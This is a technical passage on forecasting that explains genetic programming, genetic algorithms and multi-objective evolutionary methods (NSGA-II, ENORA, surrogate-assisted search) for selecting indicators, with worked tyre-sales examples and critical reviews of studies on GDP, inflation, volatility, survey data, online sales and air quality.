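The method stores each formula as a tree. Each branching point holds an operation such as +, × or max, and each end point (leaf) holds a constant or an indicator at some lag. *Time Series Forecasting for Dynamic Environments* (Wagner, Michalewicz and colleagues, 2005) gives the example $x_{t-1} + \sin(5.31\,x_{t-2})$. The plus sign is at the top, with $x_{t-1}$ on one side and the sine on the other. A multiplication sign is below the sine and has two leaves, 5.31 and $x_{t-2}$.

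A typical run has six steps:

1. Generate a large population of random trees.
2. Compute the fitness of each formula, usually its mean squared error on the training data.
3. Choose parents. In a common version, the computer draws three formulas at random and mates the best two.
4. Cut a random branch from each parent and swap the branches (crossover).
5. In a few formulas, replace a random branch with a new random one (mutation).
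6. Carry the best formula over unchanged, and return to step 2 for a fixed number of generations.

*A Genetic Programming Approach for Estimating Economic Sentiment in the Baltic Countries* (Claveria, Monte and Torra, 2021) starts with 70,000 random formulas, keeps the best 10,000 and runs for up to 100 generations, with a crossover probability of 0.75 and a mutation probability of 0.20.

Formulas tend to grow from one generation to the next, because an extra branch seldom hurts the fit to the training data and sometimes fits a little noise. Wagner and colleagues capped the total number of nodes (operations and leaves) in the population, and their formulas still often had several hundred. A more direct remedy is to penalise size:

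$$\text{fitness} = \text{MSE} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and a lower value is better. Claveria and colleagues penalise complexity, slope and curvature, and allow only the four basic arithmetic operations. It is also possible to treat error and size as two separate objectives, as multi-objective methods do.

### Three indicators and six months

Suppose a tyre maker has three candidate indicators, each lagged far enough to use in an ex ante forecast. All figures are deviations from normal, with sales in thousands of tyres.

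| Month | Registrations $C$ | Rubber price $R$ | Interest rate $I$ | Sales $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The true relationship is $y = C + \max(R, 0)$, because dealers stock up when rubber prices rise but don't cut their orders when prices fall. In month 4 the firm also sold an extra thousand tyres by chance.

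The first generation might include $C + I$, with a mean squared error of 2.17, and $\max(R,0) - I$, with an error of 5.00. Suppose crossover swaps the leaf $I$ in $C + I$ with the branch $\max(R,0)$ in the other parent. One child is then $C + \max(R,0)$, which is the true formula. Its error of 0.17 comes entirely from month 4. The other child is $I - I$, which always forecasts zero and has an error of 3.33.

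A mutation can now replace the 0 in the true formula with $I$. The result, $C + \max(R, I)$, fits all six months exactly, although interest rates are unrelated to sales. If the rubber price is −1 and the interest rate is 2 in month 7, this formula will forecast two thousand tyres too many.

The size penalty doesn't prevent the mistake. The true formula has five nodes and, with $\lambda = 0.05$, a penalised fitness of 0.42. A fifteen-node formula that adds $\max(I,0)\times\max(0-R,0)$ to it also fits every month, but is rightly rejected because it scores 0.75. However, $C + \max(R, I)$ has five nodes and scores 0.25, so it beats the true formula.

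The underlying problem is the number of possible formulas. With the operations +, −, ×, ÷ and max, and the leaves $C$, $R$, $I$ and 0, there are 3,200 trees with five nodes and about 2.2 trillion with fifteen. Many are equivalent, but six months of data are far too few to tell the rest apart. Sixty months are better, though a real search also has many more than three indicators. A forecaster therefore needs to validate the formulas on months that were not used to calculate the fitness score.

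### Counting the indicators that survive

Because the search is random, two runs on the same data can produce different formulas. Forecasters can select inputs by repeating the run and counting how often each indicator appears in the best formula from each run. If registrations appear in all 20 formulas, rubber prices in 18 and interest rates in 5, the forecaster would keep registrations and rubber prices.

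The count doesn't show whether a pattern will last, because all 20 runs use the same data, including the lucky month 4. Agreement among them shows only that the search is stable. Running each search on a different resample of the months would test this better. Near-copies also split the count, so if two rubber price indices are interchangeable, each may appear in about half the formulas, and a 60% threshold would drop both.

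An indicator can also appear in a formula without affecting the forecast, as the interest rate $I$ does in $I - I$. Shuffling the indicator's values across months and recomputing the error shows whether the formula depends on it. Chen, Zhang and Xue (2021) base a selection method on this kind of permutation in *Feature selection to improve generalization of genetic programming for high-dimensional symbolic regression*.

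Claveria and colleagues evolved one formula from an industry survey and one from a consumer survey for each of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and the European Union, with growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as the target. They then counted how often each survey question appeared in the formulas. Among the industry questions, firms' production expectations appeared most often, followed by their competitive position outside the EU. No single consumer question dominated, but the most useful ones concerned the general economic situation, unemployment and major purchases. The ranking is rough because there were only four formulas per survey.

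Wagner and colleagues kept evolving their formulas as new data arrived, and in their inflation forecasts the term $\sin(u_{t-11} - u_t)$, where $u$ is the unemployment rate, appeared in 1976 and recurred until 1983. This persistence is fair evidence that changes in unemployment were useful. The sine is harder to defend, because it gives almost the same value for a very large change in unemployment as for no change. With unemployment measured in percentage points, a change of one point gives 0.84 and a change of two gives 0.91, but a change of three gives only 0.14. A forecaster could reasonably use changes in unemployment as an indicator without using this formula.

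### Genetic algorithms search over lists

Genetic algorithms use the same cycle of fitness, crossover and mutation, but each candidate is a list of fixed length. When the algorithm is choosing inputs, each list has a 1 or a 0 for every indicator, so (1, 1, 0) includes registrations and rubber prices but leaves out interest rates. Three indicators give only eight possible lists. The algorithm fits a model of a predetermined form, such as a linear regression, to the included indicators and uses the model's error as the fitness. Forecasters have also used genetic algorithms to tune the coefficients of a model they had already chosen. According to Wagner and colleagues, this was the main use of genetic algorithms in forecasting when they wrote.

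A linear regression on list (1, 1, 0) can't reproduce the bend at zero in the tyre example unless someone adds $\max(R,0)$ to the candidate pool. This hardly matters on the six months above. Least squares can fit three coefficients to the data, so the regression's error is 0.12, slightly below the true formula's 0.17. Plain genetic programming has no such fitting step, so if the best weight is 0.37, the search has to build that number from random constants, which is slow and imprecise.

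### A comparison with partial mutual information and partial correlation

Hydrologists were early users of genetic programming for selecting inputs. *Improving Runoff Forecasting by Input Variable Selection in Genetic Programming* (Muttil and Liong, 2001) applies it to the relationship between rainfall and runoff. *Selection of significant input variables for time series forecasting* (Tran, Muttil and Perera, 2015) compares genetic programming with partial mutual information and partial linear correlation on four artificial and two real datasets.

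Of the three methods, they recommend partial linear correlation because it is computationally simple, and genetic programming because it can detect nonlinear relationships. Their evidence for this ability is genetic programming's "relatively good performance" on one artificial dataset with a complex nonlinear structure. That is thin support for generally preferring it to partial mutual information, which can also detect nonlinear dependence. The case for partial linear correlation is stronger because Galelli and colleagues had also found that it was fast and that it was accurate on a short linear series.

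Their abstract and highlights report how well the methods select inputs but give no forecast errors. On the artificial datasets, that means comparing the selected inputs with the known true ones. On the two real datasets, the selections can show only whether the methods agree. The artificial series in the 2011 study by Tran and colleagues showed that finding the right inputs doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

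Tran and colleagues advise treating an input as significant if both recommended methods select it. As a hypothetical example, if each method wrongly accepts a useless candidate 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept it only 0.25% of the time. Among 15 useless candidates, the expected number accepted falls from 0.75 with one method to 0.04 with both.

In practice the two methods' mistakes won't be independent, because a useless indicator that happens to move with sales for 60 months will score well on both. Even if the mistakes were independent, a pool of 10,000 useless indicators would leave 25 false inputs, which is a lot for a monthly model.

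Partial linear correlation will usually miss an input with a purely U-shaped effect, so a forecaster who keeps only the inputs that both methods select will usually lose the kind of input that justified using genetic programming. It seems more sensible to accept the shared inputs first, then use held-back data to test the ones that only genetic programming selects.

### Evolved transforms inside a linear model

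Arthur Kordon of Dow Chemical proposed a compromise in 2014 that keeps a standard linear forecasting model and uses genetic programming only to transform its inputs. The linear model is ARIMAX, short for autoregressive integrated moving average with explanatory variables. "Integrated" means that the model can work with changes in the target instead of its level. With $y$ as the target after any such differencing, a simple version is

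$$y_t = c + \sum_r \phi_r\, y_{t-r} + \sum_q \theta_q\, \varepsilon_{t-q} + \sum_p \gamma_p\, g_p(x) + \varepsilon_t .$$

The $\phi$ terms use past values of the target and the $\theta$ terms use past forecast errors. An ordinary ARIMAX model uses each economic driver $x$ directly, but Kordon's scheme uses evolved transforms $g_p$ of the drivers instead. A static transform, such as the ratio of an oil price to a gas price, uses values from a single month. A dynamic transform, such as this month's oil price divided by the price three months ago, combines values from several months.

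This division of labour solves the problem of imprecise constants, because the forecasting software estimates each weight $\gamma_p$ in the usual way. Kordon adds that a firm can keep its existing software, its staff need little training, and nobody has to develop a new theory of nonlinear time series.

The evidence is two business applications from raw-materials forecasting, both chosen by the scheme's designer. Two such cases can show that the scheme is workable in a large company, but not how often transformed drivers forecast better than the same drivers entered directly. Measuring this would require many products and a test period not used to evolve the transforms.

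A transform that combines three drivers adds only one coefficient, so the final model looks small even though the search may have tried millions of transforms to find it. The standard errors that the software reports for $\gamma_p$ don't account for that search. If the firm has to forecast a driver before transforming it, the transform can also enlarge the forecast error. For example, if a driver forecast is 10% too high, its square is 21% too high.

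*Integrating data mining and forecasting* (Analytics, 2013) describes Dow's broader programme for using outside series. Kordon, Kotanchek and Kotanchek, in *How Competitive Is Genetic Programming in Business Data Science Applications?*, later named nonlinear business forecasting as one of two high-value business uses of genetic programming. They also called for a marketing strategy aimed at statisticians and machine-learning specialists, which suggests that adoption was slow.

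### US growth and inflation

Wagner and colleagues report some of the most favourable results on economic data. Their version of genetic programming adjusts how many past observations it learns from, so it can drop old data after the economy changes. On an artificial series of 60 values whose formula changes twice, this lowered the average mean squared error from 40.0 to 3.0, and to 1.9 when the program could also reuse formulas saved from earlier periods. That experiment had only one input, so it tested adaptation to change but not the selection of indicators.

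For US GDP, they used 29 monthly indicators of employment, finance, production, sales and business opinion. They forecast growth in each of the 33 quarters from early 1995 to early 2003, once one month of that quarter's data was available. The main benchmark was a linear system by the economists Kitchen and Monaco, which used the same indicators plus one more. The other was an autoregression, a linear model that predicts GDP growth from its own past values.

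For inflation, formulas evolved by genetic programming forecast US consumer prices twelve months ahead, from 1970 to 1983. They used the same inputs as the benchmark, a Phillips curve, which is a linear model that predicts inflation from unemployment and past inflation.

They ran each experiment with three fitness measures: squared error, absolute error, and a mixture of the two. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

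| Forecast | GDP growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear benchmark with indicators | 1.85 | 2.4 |
| Autoregression | 2.46 | not included |
| Genetic programming, squared error | 1.87 | 2.3 |
| Genetic programming, mixture | 1.80 | 2.6 |
| Genetic programming, absolute error | 1.57 | 2.6 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that their model improved on the benchmarks for both GDP and inflation. With the best fitness measure for each series, it did, by 15% for GDP and about 4% for inflation. But absolute error was the best measure for GDP and among the worst for inflation, while squared error was best for inflation and worst for GDP. They suggest that squared error suits volatile periods, which is plausible, but they proposed this after seeing the results. A forecaster who had chosen squared error in advance would have roughly tied with both linear models.

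The published figures also depend on combining runs. For each forecast after the first, Wagner and colleagues averaged the forecasts of the three runs, out of 20, that had been most accurate in the previous period. This is fair, since it uses only past errors. The average single run with squared-error fitness had a mean squared error of 4.01 for GDP, whose square root, 2.00, is worse than the linear system's. Conventional genetic programming, with no adjustable window, came to 2.23.

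The autoregression is a weak benchmark here. Growth averaged 3.26% a year from 1951 to 1994. The mean and standard deviation that Wagner and colleagues give for the test period imply that always forecasting 3.26% would have had a root mean squared error of about 2.15. That is lower than the error of the autoregression (2.46) and of the average conventional run.

The GDP experiment still gives good evidence that monthly indicators help, since the linear system's error was 25% below the autoregression's. Selection contributed little to this improvement, because Kitchen and Monaco fitted a separate regression for each of their 30 indicators and combined all the forecasts. Any further gain from genetic programming could come from choosing among the indicators, from the nonlinear formulas, from the adjustable window or from using data that began in 1951 instead of 1982. In the inflation experiment,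 both models had the same inputs, so a better choice of indicators can't explain the small gain with squared error.

### Stock-market volatility

Yin, O'Sullivan and Brabazon (2015), in *An Analysis of the Performance of Genetic Programming for Realised Volatility Forecasting*, make a comparison that comes closer to separating the effect of the inputs from that of the model's form. They forecast the next day's realised volatility of futures on the FTSE 100, the index of large London-listed companies. Realised volatility measures how much prices moved within the day, here calculated from five-minute returns.

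They had 23 candidate inputs, including past volatility, trading volume, the number of transactions, the gap between buying and selling prices, interest rates and the volatility implied by option prices. They limited trees to a depth of six to reduce overfitting. Each run evolved 50,000 formulas over 50 generations, and they averaged the forecasts of ten runs. The test covered 129 trading days from July to December 2004. Every day, they ran a new search on all data up to the day before.

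One benchmark, HAR, is a linear regression on volatility over the past day, week and month. Another, GARCH, models both volatility and how much that volatility fluctuates. The third is stepwise linear regression, which adds or drops inputs according to their statistical significance. Its candidate inputs were the same market variables available to genetic programming.

| Model | Inputs available | Root mean squared error (percentage points) | Variance explained |
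|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | Past volatility | 1.74 | 30.4% |
| GARCH | Past volatility | 1.74 | 29.7% |
| Stepwise regression | All candidates | 1.75 | 25.4% |
| Genetic programming | All candidates | 1.61 | 39.3% |

Genetic programming lowered the error by 7% to 8%. The gain was significant against all three benchmarks on the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether two forecasts differ in accuracy by more than chance would explain.

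Market variables alone can't explain the gain, because the stepwise regression also had them and did no better than HAR. Yin and colleagues credit both the market variables and the nonlinear form. Averaging ten runs may also have contributed, but they don't test it separately. If the errors of single runs had a pairwise correlation of 0.85, averaging ten of them would cut the root mean squared error by 7%, nearly the whole difference. Averaging ten stepwise regressions, each fitted to a different resample of the days, would have made the comparison fairer.

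The evolved formulas often included past volatility and the average time between trades. Their forecasts moved too little, with actual volatility changing by about 1.28 points for each point of change in the forecast. They also missed some information that the stepwise linear model had used, as adding its forecast to the evolved one in a regression raised the variance explained, adjusted for the extra input, from 38.8% to 44.4%. The result is good, but it covers half a year of daily data from one market, and volatility is much easier to predict from its own past than most sales series are.

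### Business and consumer surveys

Surveys of economic opinion are natural candidates for indicators because they come out well before the official GDP figures. Claveria, Monte and Torra (2017), in *Using Survey Data to Forecast Real Activity with Evolutionary Algorithms*, used twelve questions from a survey of economic experts in fourteen European countries, with data from the third quarter of 2000 to the first quarter of 2014. They evolved one formula from the six questions about current conditions and another from the six about the next six months. Each formula was the same for all fourteen countries.

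The benchmark was a naive forecast that repeats the growth rate from two quarters earlier. The formula for current conditions had a lower mean absolute error in eleven countries, but the difference was significant only in Austria, where the error was 24% lower. The formula based on expectations did better only in Germany, by 3%. In Spain, its error was more than four times that of the naive forecast.

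Claveria and colleagues then combined the two formulas, weighting them for each country to minimise the squared forecast errors. The combination beat the naive forecast in eleven countries, significantly so in Austria, Belgium and Portugal.

Even these modest results are probably too favourable, because the errors cover 2000 to 2014, which appears to include quarters used to develop the formulas and weights. During the financial crisis, the formula for current conditions beat the naive forecast in thirteen countries, since a naive forecast is always late at a turning point. After the crisis it did so in only three, and in Austria by just 0.1%. The study also didn't include a linear model with the same survey questions, so it can't show whether a better choice of questions or a simpler formula would have helped.

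In their 2021 study, Claveria and colleagues evolved the formulas on data from 2003 to 2015 and tested them on separate data from the next fourteen quarters, early 2016 to mid-2019. For each economy, they combined the industry and consumer formulas. The benchmark was an autoregression that they re-estimated as new data came in.

| Root mean squared error (percentage points) | Survey formulas | Autoregression, 2 quarters ahead | Autoregression, 4 quarters ahead | Autoregression, 8 quarters ahead |
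|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1.36 | 1.97 | 3.45 | 4.29 |
| Latvia | 1.54 | 1.97 | 3.21 | 4.16 |
| Lithuania | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| European Union | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 1.02 |

For forecasts two quarters ahead, the survey formulas did better in Estonia and Latvia and worse in the other two economies, but none of the differences was significant. Claveria and colleagues report that the survey formulas do relatively better at longer horizons, with significant gains in Estonia at four quarters and in Estonia and Latvia at eight.

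But the survey figure is the same at every horizon, because the formulas always use recent survey answers. At eight quarters, this compares an estimate based on the current quarter's surveys with an autoregressive forecast made two years earlier. It shows that newer information is better than older information, but a firm that needs a forecast two years ahead doesn't yet have the survey answers the formulas would need.

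They also compared each evolved formula with the European Commission's confidence indicator for the same survey, rescaled to GDP growth. The evolved formulas were significantly more accurate in three of eight cases: Lithuanian industry, Latvian consumers and EU consumers. The gap in error was large for EU consumers (0.50 against 3.97) because the confidence indicator did very poorly there, missing by nearly four points in an economy that was growing by about 2% a year.

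Half of the eight evolved formulas are plain weighted sums. Estonia's industry formula, for example, gives a weight of 0.22 to each of three survey questions, on production expectations, employment expectations and competitive position outside the EU. In these cases genetic programming in effect chose inputs and lags for a linear model, and a linear method could have searched the same pool with much less computation. The significant gain for Latvian consumers came from one of these weighted sums, so a nonlinear form can't explain it.

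A later study, *A genetic programming approach for economic forecasting with survey expectations* (2022), covered 19 European economies and evolved the formulas again in each test period. Re-evolving the formulas is closer to how a forecaster would use them, and probably helps when the link between surveys and growth changes. The forecasts were more accurate than those of the time-series benchmarks, but this mainly supports using surveys, since a linear model with the same survey questions might have done as well.

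### Tests with no significant gain

In *Forecasting the US CPI*, Álvarez-Díaz and Gupta forecast monthly US consumer prices from past prices alone, using data from 1980 to 2013. They compared genetic programming and a neural network with several linear models, and because no model used outside indicators, the comparison isolates the value of a nonlinear form. For this series at least, nonlinearity brought little benefit. A seasonal linear model tended to have the smallest errors, although its advantage over the nonlinear methods and the larger autoregressions was not statistically significant.

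*Forecasting the periodic net discount rate with genetic programming* (2009) reached a similar result for the net discount rate, which is roughly the interest rate minus wage growth. Courts and valuers use this rate to convert future earnings into a present sum. The study used an extension of genetic programming that chooses its own data window, as Wagner and colleagues had done for GDP. Over the full sample, its out-of-sample forecasts were not significantly better than those of a linear model or a random walk, which simply repeats the last value. After 1982, a linear model with three past values had lower errors.

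### From thirty candidates to thousands

The economic studies that used outside indicators ran genetic programming on small pools of candidate inputs, from two for US inflation to 29 for GDP. People had already picked most of these inputs for their known connection with the target. Chen and colleagues report that genetic programming typically generalises poorly when the pool is large, and they recommend selecting inputs before the evolution starts.

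Part of the difficulty is the number of candidate inputs. Suppose a forecaster searched the 814,212 candidates in Sagaert and colleagues' tyre study, using the population sizes from Claveria and colleagues' 2021 study and trees with eight leaves each. The 70,000 starting formulas could hold at most 560,000 inputs, and the 10,000 kept after the first cut at most 80,000. At least 90% of the candidates would then be absent from the population. Crossover only rearranges inputs already present, so the absent candidates could enter only through mutation, and most would never be tried.

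## Multi-objective evolutionary selection for online sales and air quality

A genetic algorithm that searches over lists of inputs needs a single score for each list. If that score includes a penalty for size, the forecaster has to decide before the search how much an input must improve accuracy to be included. Multi-objective evolutionary selection, which is usually a wrapper method, postpones this decision. It gives each list two scores, the forecast error and the number of inputs, and returns a range of compromises between them.

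### Dominance and the Pareto front

As in a genetic algorithm, each subset of the candidate pool is a string of zeros and ones. One subset dominates another if it is no worse on either objective and better on at least one. The subsets that no other subset dominates form the Pareto front.

Suppose a search has produced five subsets:

| Subset | Inputs | Error | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10.0 | none |
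| B | 3 | 9.2 | none |
| C | 4 | 9.5 | B |
| D | 6 | 8.9 | none |
| E | 6 | 9.6 | B, C and D |

B has fewer inputs and a lower error than C. D has as many inputs as E but a lower error. The Pareto front therefore consists of A, B and D, and moving along it to a lower error always requires more inputs.

Minimising a single penalised score, such as error plus $\lambda$ times the number of inputs, would return only one of the three: D if $\lambda$ is below 0.1, B if it is between 0.1 and 0.8, and A if it is higher. The front shows all three, so the forecaster can see how much each extra input reduces the error before choosing.

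The usual choice is the subset with the lowest validation error, here D. The number of inputs then affects which subsets the search explores, but not which one is finally chosen. B may well be the better choice, because going from two inputs to three lowers the error by 0.8, while the next three inputs together lower it by only 0.3, which could easily be chance.

### How NSGA-II and ENORA rank and keep subsets

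The most widely used algorithm of this type is NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm. It goes through the usual generations of crossover and mutation, but ranks subsets by dominance instead of a single score. Each generation has four steps:

1. Give rank 1 to the subsets on the front. Set them aside, find the front of the remainder, give it rank 2, and so on.
2. Draw two subsets at random and keep the better-ranked one as a parent. Repeat until there are enough parents.
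3. Create children from the parents, and train the model on each child to get its error.
4. Put the children together with the current population, rank them all again, and keep the best half.

In the example, A, B and D have rank 1, C has rank 2 and E has rank 3. If the algorithm can keep only four subsets, it discards E.

When two subsets have the same rank, NSGA-II selects the one in the emptier part of the front. It measures this by crowding distance. For each objective, it divides the gap between the subset's two neighbours by that objective's range, then adds up the results. For B this is $(6-2)/4 + (10.0-8.9)/1.1 = 2$. A and D are at the ends of the front and get an infinite distance, so the algorithm never discards them before a subset that lies between them.

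ENORA (Evolutionary Non-dominated Radial slots based Algorithm) differs only in the ranking. It rescales both objectives to run from 0 to 1 and computes an angle for each subset,

$$\alpha = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{rescaled number of inputs}}{\text{rescaled error}}\right).$$

It then divides the range from 0 to 90 degrees into as many slots as there are subsets in the population and ranks each subset only against others in its slot.

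With five subsets, each slot covers 18 degrees. A is at 0 degrees, B and C are both at 42.5, E is at 57.5 and D is at 90. B and C share a slot, so C gets rank 2. E is alone in its slot and gets rank 1, although three other subsets dominate it. Given C and E as possible parents, NSGA-II picks C and ENORA picks E. Keeping inferior subsets like E preserves variety, which may later lead to better subsets in a region that NSGA-II would have stopped searching.

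### Online sales of 751 products

Jiménez, Sánchez and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-objective evolutionary feature selection for online sales forecasting*, compared the two algorithms on data from a prediction contest on the website Kaggle. The dataset gives monthly online sales of 751 products for the first twelve months after launch. It also has 546 features per product, which describe the product, its advertising campaign, and its announcement and launch dates. The organisers coded the features so that nobody can tell what each one stands for.

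Each model predicts a product's sales in a given month, such as its fifth, from what is known about the product and its campaign. The models don't use past sales, and none of these inputs is a market indicator in the sense of a producer price or an interest rate.

Jiménez and colleagues removed features that hardly varied, leaving 163, and treated each of the twelve months as a separate problem. They scored each subset by training a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different resample of the data. They used only ten trees to save time. Each run had a population of 1,000 and lasted 100 generations, so it scored 100,000 subsets. They ran each algorithm 30 times for each month, then chose the subset on the front with the lowest error in ten-fold cross-validation.

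One benchmark was the random forest with all 163 features. The other was recursive feature elimination, a wrapper that starts with every feature, drops the least useful ones step by step, and keeps the number of features that performed best. The table gives the root mean squared error in ten-fold cross-validation, with the number of features in brackets.

| Month after launch | ENORA | NSGA-II | Recursive elimination | All 163 features |
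|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,890 (17) | 25,084 (17) | 27,875 (95) | 29,462 |
| 2 | 11,843 (15) | 11,924 (11) | 14,534 (120) | 15,003 |
| 3 | 6,265 (19) | 6,368 (11) | 6,630 (137) | 6,692 |
| 4 | 3,812 (49) | 3,840 (10) | 4,169 (78) | 4,315 |
| 5 | 2,635 (10) | 2,667 (13) | 3,534 (18) | 3,937 |
| 6 | 1,592 (9) | 1,615 (9) | 1,750 (16) | 1,846 |
| 7 | 1,269 (9) | 1,258 (11) | 1,279 (26) | 1,370 |
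| 8 | 1,226 (23) | 1,248 (14) | 1,288 (130) | 1,320 |
| 9 | 1,122 (27) | 1,195 (11) | 1,218 (80) | 1,294 |
| 10 | 1,005 (14) | 1,021 (5) | 1,086 (162) | 1,084 |
| 11 | 753 (33) | 754 (9) | 762 (22) | 826 |
| 12 | 801 (13) | 807 (11) | 856 (157) | 857 |

(Jiménez and colleagues label the months January to December and read them as calendar months. Since the data count from each product's launch, their finding that "April" stands apart from the other months is really about the fourth month on sale.)

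ENORA's subsets had errors 6% to 33% below those of the full set, with a median reduction of about 10%. In rank-based significance tests over the twelve months, ENORA beat both the full set and recursive elimination. It did not differ significantly from NSGA-II ($p = 0.39$), and in most months their errors differed by less than 2%. ENORA found better fronts than NSGA-II in all twelve months by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a front dominates. This better search made little difference to the error of the chosen subset.

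The gain mostly disappears with other forecasting models. Jiménez and colleagues gave the same subsets to nine other regression methods, including ridge regression and a version of LASSO. The average error was 7,143 with ENORA's features, 7,176 with NSGA-II's, 7,429 with those from recursive elimination and 7,691 with all the features, and the differences were not significant ($p = 0.51$). Jiménez and colleagues take ENORA's average as a sign that its choice is robust, but the first month, when sales are largest, makes up 44% of ENORA's total error. ENORA's features gave the lowest average error in only two months, while NSGA-II's and those from recursive elimination did so in five months each.

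A more basic problem is that the search, the final choice and the published errors all relied on cross-validation on the same 751 products. Jiménez and colleagues repeated the last step 30 times with new folds, which averages out luck in how the products are split but not luck in which products are in the dataset. The comparison is also uneven, since each evolutionary algorithm scored three million subsets per month, recursive elimination compared at most 163 sizes, and the full set involved no search.

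The folds also divide the products at random, so a model can learn from a product launched later to predict one launched earlier. The sales figures for the competition's own test set are not public, so Jiménez and colleagues compared their cross-validated error with the competition's leaderboard instead. On average, it would have placed them in the top 42%. This comparison favours the selected features, because the competitors were scored on products they had not seen. The study does not show whether selection lowered error on data that was not used to select the features.

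### Why a large search overfits

To see how large this bias can be, suppose the noise in the target has a variance of 1 and a search tries 100,000 useless subsets of indicators. Each subset adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the forecasts. The true mean squared error is then 1.09 for every subset, compared with 1.00 with no indicators.

If the validation period is twelve months, the luckiest subset will typically have a measured error of about 0.45, because its wobble happens to match the noise in those months. With 200 validation days, the figure is about 0.91. In both cases the search would select inputs that make the forecast 9% worse, but their measured error would look like an improvement. Real subsets share many inputs, so they have fewer independent chances to match the noise than this example assumes, and the bias is smaller. It is still much more dangerous for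 a firm with 60 months of sales than for a weather station with years of daily readings.

Cross-validation inside the search makes each score less noisy, but the search still picks the lowest of many scores. Using few inputs helps the fitted model more than it restrains the search, because 163 candidates still allow nearly three quadrillion subsets of exactly ten.

A test period excluded from the search can reveal overfitting, though it doesn't prevent it. Later studies from the same group at the University of Murcia reserve the last fifth of each record as a test period.

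### Surrogates for neural networks

One ENORA run on the sales data took nine hours on average, even with forests of only ten trees, and the full experiment needed 360 such runs. Training a neural network 100,000 times would take far longer. The Murcia group has mostly worked with long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, recurrent networks that learn what to remember and what to discard.

In *Surrogate-assisted and filter-based multi-objective evolutionary feature selection for deep learning* (2023), Espinosa, Jiménez and Palma train one network with all inputs. To score a subset, they set every unselected input to zero in the validation data and measure how well this fixed network predicts. The network is a surrogate for the model they would otherwise have to train for each subset. When the search ends, they train a new network for each subset on the front, at most 100, and pick the one that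 predicts best on the validation data.

They also tried two extra objectives. The first is the sum of the selected inputs' correlations with the target, and the second is the sum of their scores from ReliefF, a filter that favours inputs whose values differ between similar observations with different outcomes. Both sums grow as inputs are added, so these objectives conflict with minimising the number of inputs.

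The first dataset has daily air quality readings from La Aljorra in south-eastern Spain from 2017 to 2020. The target was nitrogen dioxide up to seven days ahead, and the candidates were twelve series (including the target's own past) at seven lags each, or 84 inputs. The second dataset has readings taken every 15 minutes in a house in Valencia over seven weeks in 2012. The target was indoor temperature up to four steps ahead, with 57 candidates. In both cases, the first 60% of the data was used for training, the next 20% for validation and the last 20% for testing.

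The error in the table is an equally weighted average of the root mean squared error, the mean absolute error and one minus the correlation between forecast and outcome, all computed on the test data.

| Selection method | Nitrogen dioxide: error (inputs) | Indoor temperature: error (inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate search, best set of objectives | 0.130 (16) | 0.0115 (10) |
| Surrogate search, error and number of inputs only | 0.144 (2) | 0.0136 (4) |
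| Ranking by correlation, size chosen with LSTM | 0.144 (2) | 0.0141 (28) |
| Ranking by ReliefF, size chosen with LSTM | 0.144 (2) | 0.0219 (9) |
| Multi-objective wrapper with random forest | 0.188 (6) | 0.0394 (1) |
| Multi-objective wrapper with linear regression | 0.224 (14) | 0.0394 (1) |
| Selection by random forest importance | 0.207 (1) | 0.0130 (6) |
| CancelOut, a network layer that weakens poor inputs | 0.245 (84) | 0.0168 (57) |
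| All inputs | 0.276 (84) | 0.0168 (57) |

Selecting inputs cut the error by 53% for nitrogen dioxide and 32% for temperature compared with using every input. These are out-of-sample gains, since the best set of objectives also had the lowest validation error in both cases. But ranking inputs by correlation and using the network to choose how many to keep achieved much of the gain in only four to five minutes. Its error for nitrogen dioxide was 0.144, the same as that of the evolutionary search with the two standard objectives. Only the extra objectives reduced the error to 0.130. Espinosa and colleagues tested for significance only between their own variants, so the evidence for an advantage over correlation ranking comes from a single test period for each dataset.

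The nitrogen dioxide test period was also unusual, because the last fifth of the record starts in mid-March 2020, just as Spain went into lockdown and traffic collapsed. The results may partly reflect which network was most accurate when the air was exceptionally clean.

The surrogate was a poor guide to whether dropping inputs would help. Its root mean squared error on the validation data rose from 0.180 with all 84 inputs to 0.194 with the 16 chosen ones, yet a network trained on only those 16 had less than half the test error of one trained on all 84. The surrogate shows how much one trained network relies on an input, but a network retrained without that input can compensate. For example, if two rubber price indices are nearly identical, the surrogate may use both and lose accuracy when either is missing, whereas a new network would put more weight on the one that remains.

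A longer search didn't lower the test error for nitrogen dioxide either. It was 0.144 again with a million evaluations instead of 100,000 and lower crossover and mutation rates.

A seven-day forecast built one day at a time is ex ante only if the forecaster also predicts the weather and the other pollutants. The root mean squared error rose only from 0.081 at one day ahead to 0.087 at seven, a surprisingly small increase if these daily air pollution forecasts were ex ante.

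Related studies avoid retraining in different ways. In *Multi-Surrogate Assisted Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Feature Selection*, Espinosa and Jimenez use several surrogates and report that, on air quality data, these beat conventional wrappers given the same run time. In *Permutation-based multi-objective evolutionary feature selection for high-dimensional data*, Espinosa, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) shuffle inputs instead of retraining, although not for time series.

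In *Surrogate-assisted multi-objective evolutionary feature selection of generation-based fixed evolution control*, Espinosa Fernández, Jiménez Barrionuevo and Palma Méndez (2024) update the surrogate during the search, which addresses the weakness of a network trained only once. They tested the method on air quality, indoor temperature and the oil temperature of electricity transformers, and compared forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test. On test data, the method improved on the group's earlier surrogate methods by 24%, on simpler surrogate methods without an evolutionary search by 35%, and on the conventional LSTM wrapper by 14%.

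The last figure is surprising because a surrogate is supposed to approximate the conventional wrapper. The reason may be that the conventional wrapper has to train a network for every subset, so it can try far fewer subsets in a reasonable time.

### Blocks of time as objectives

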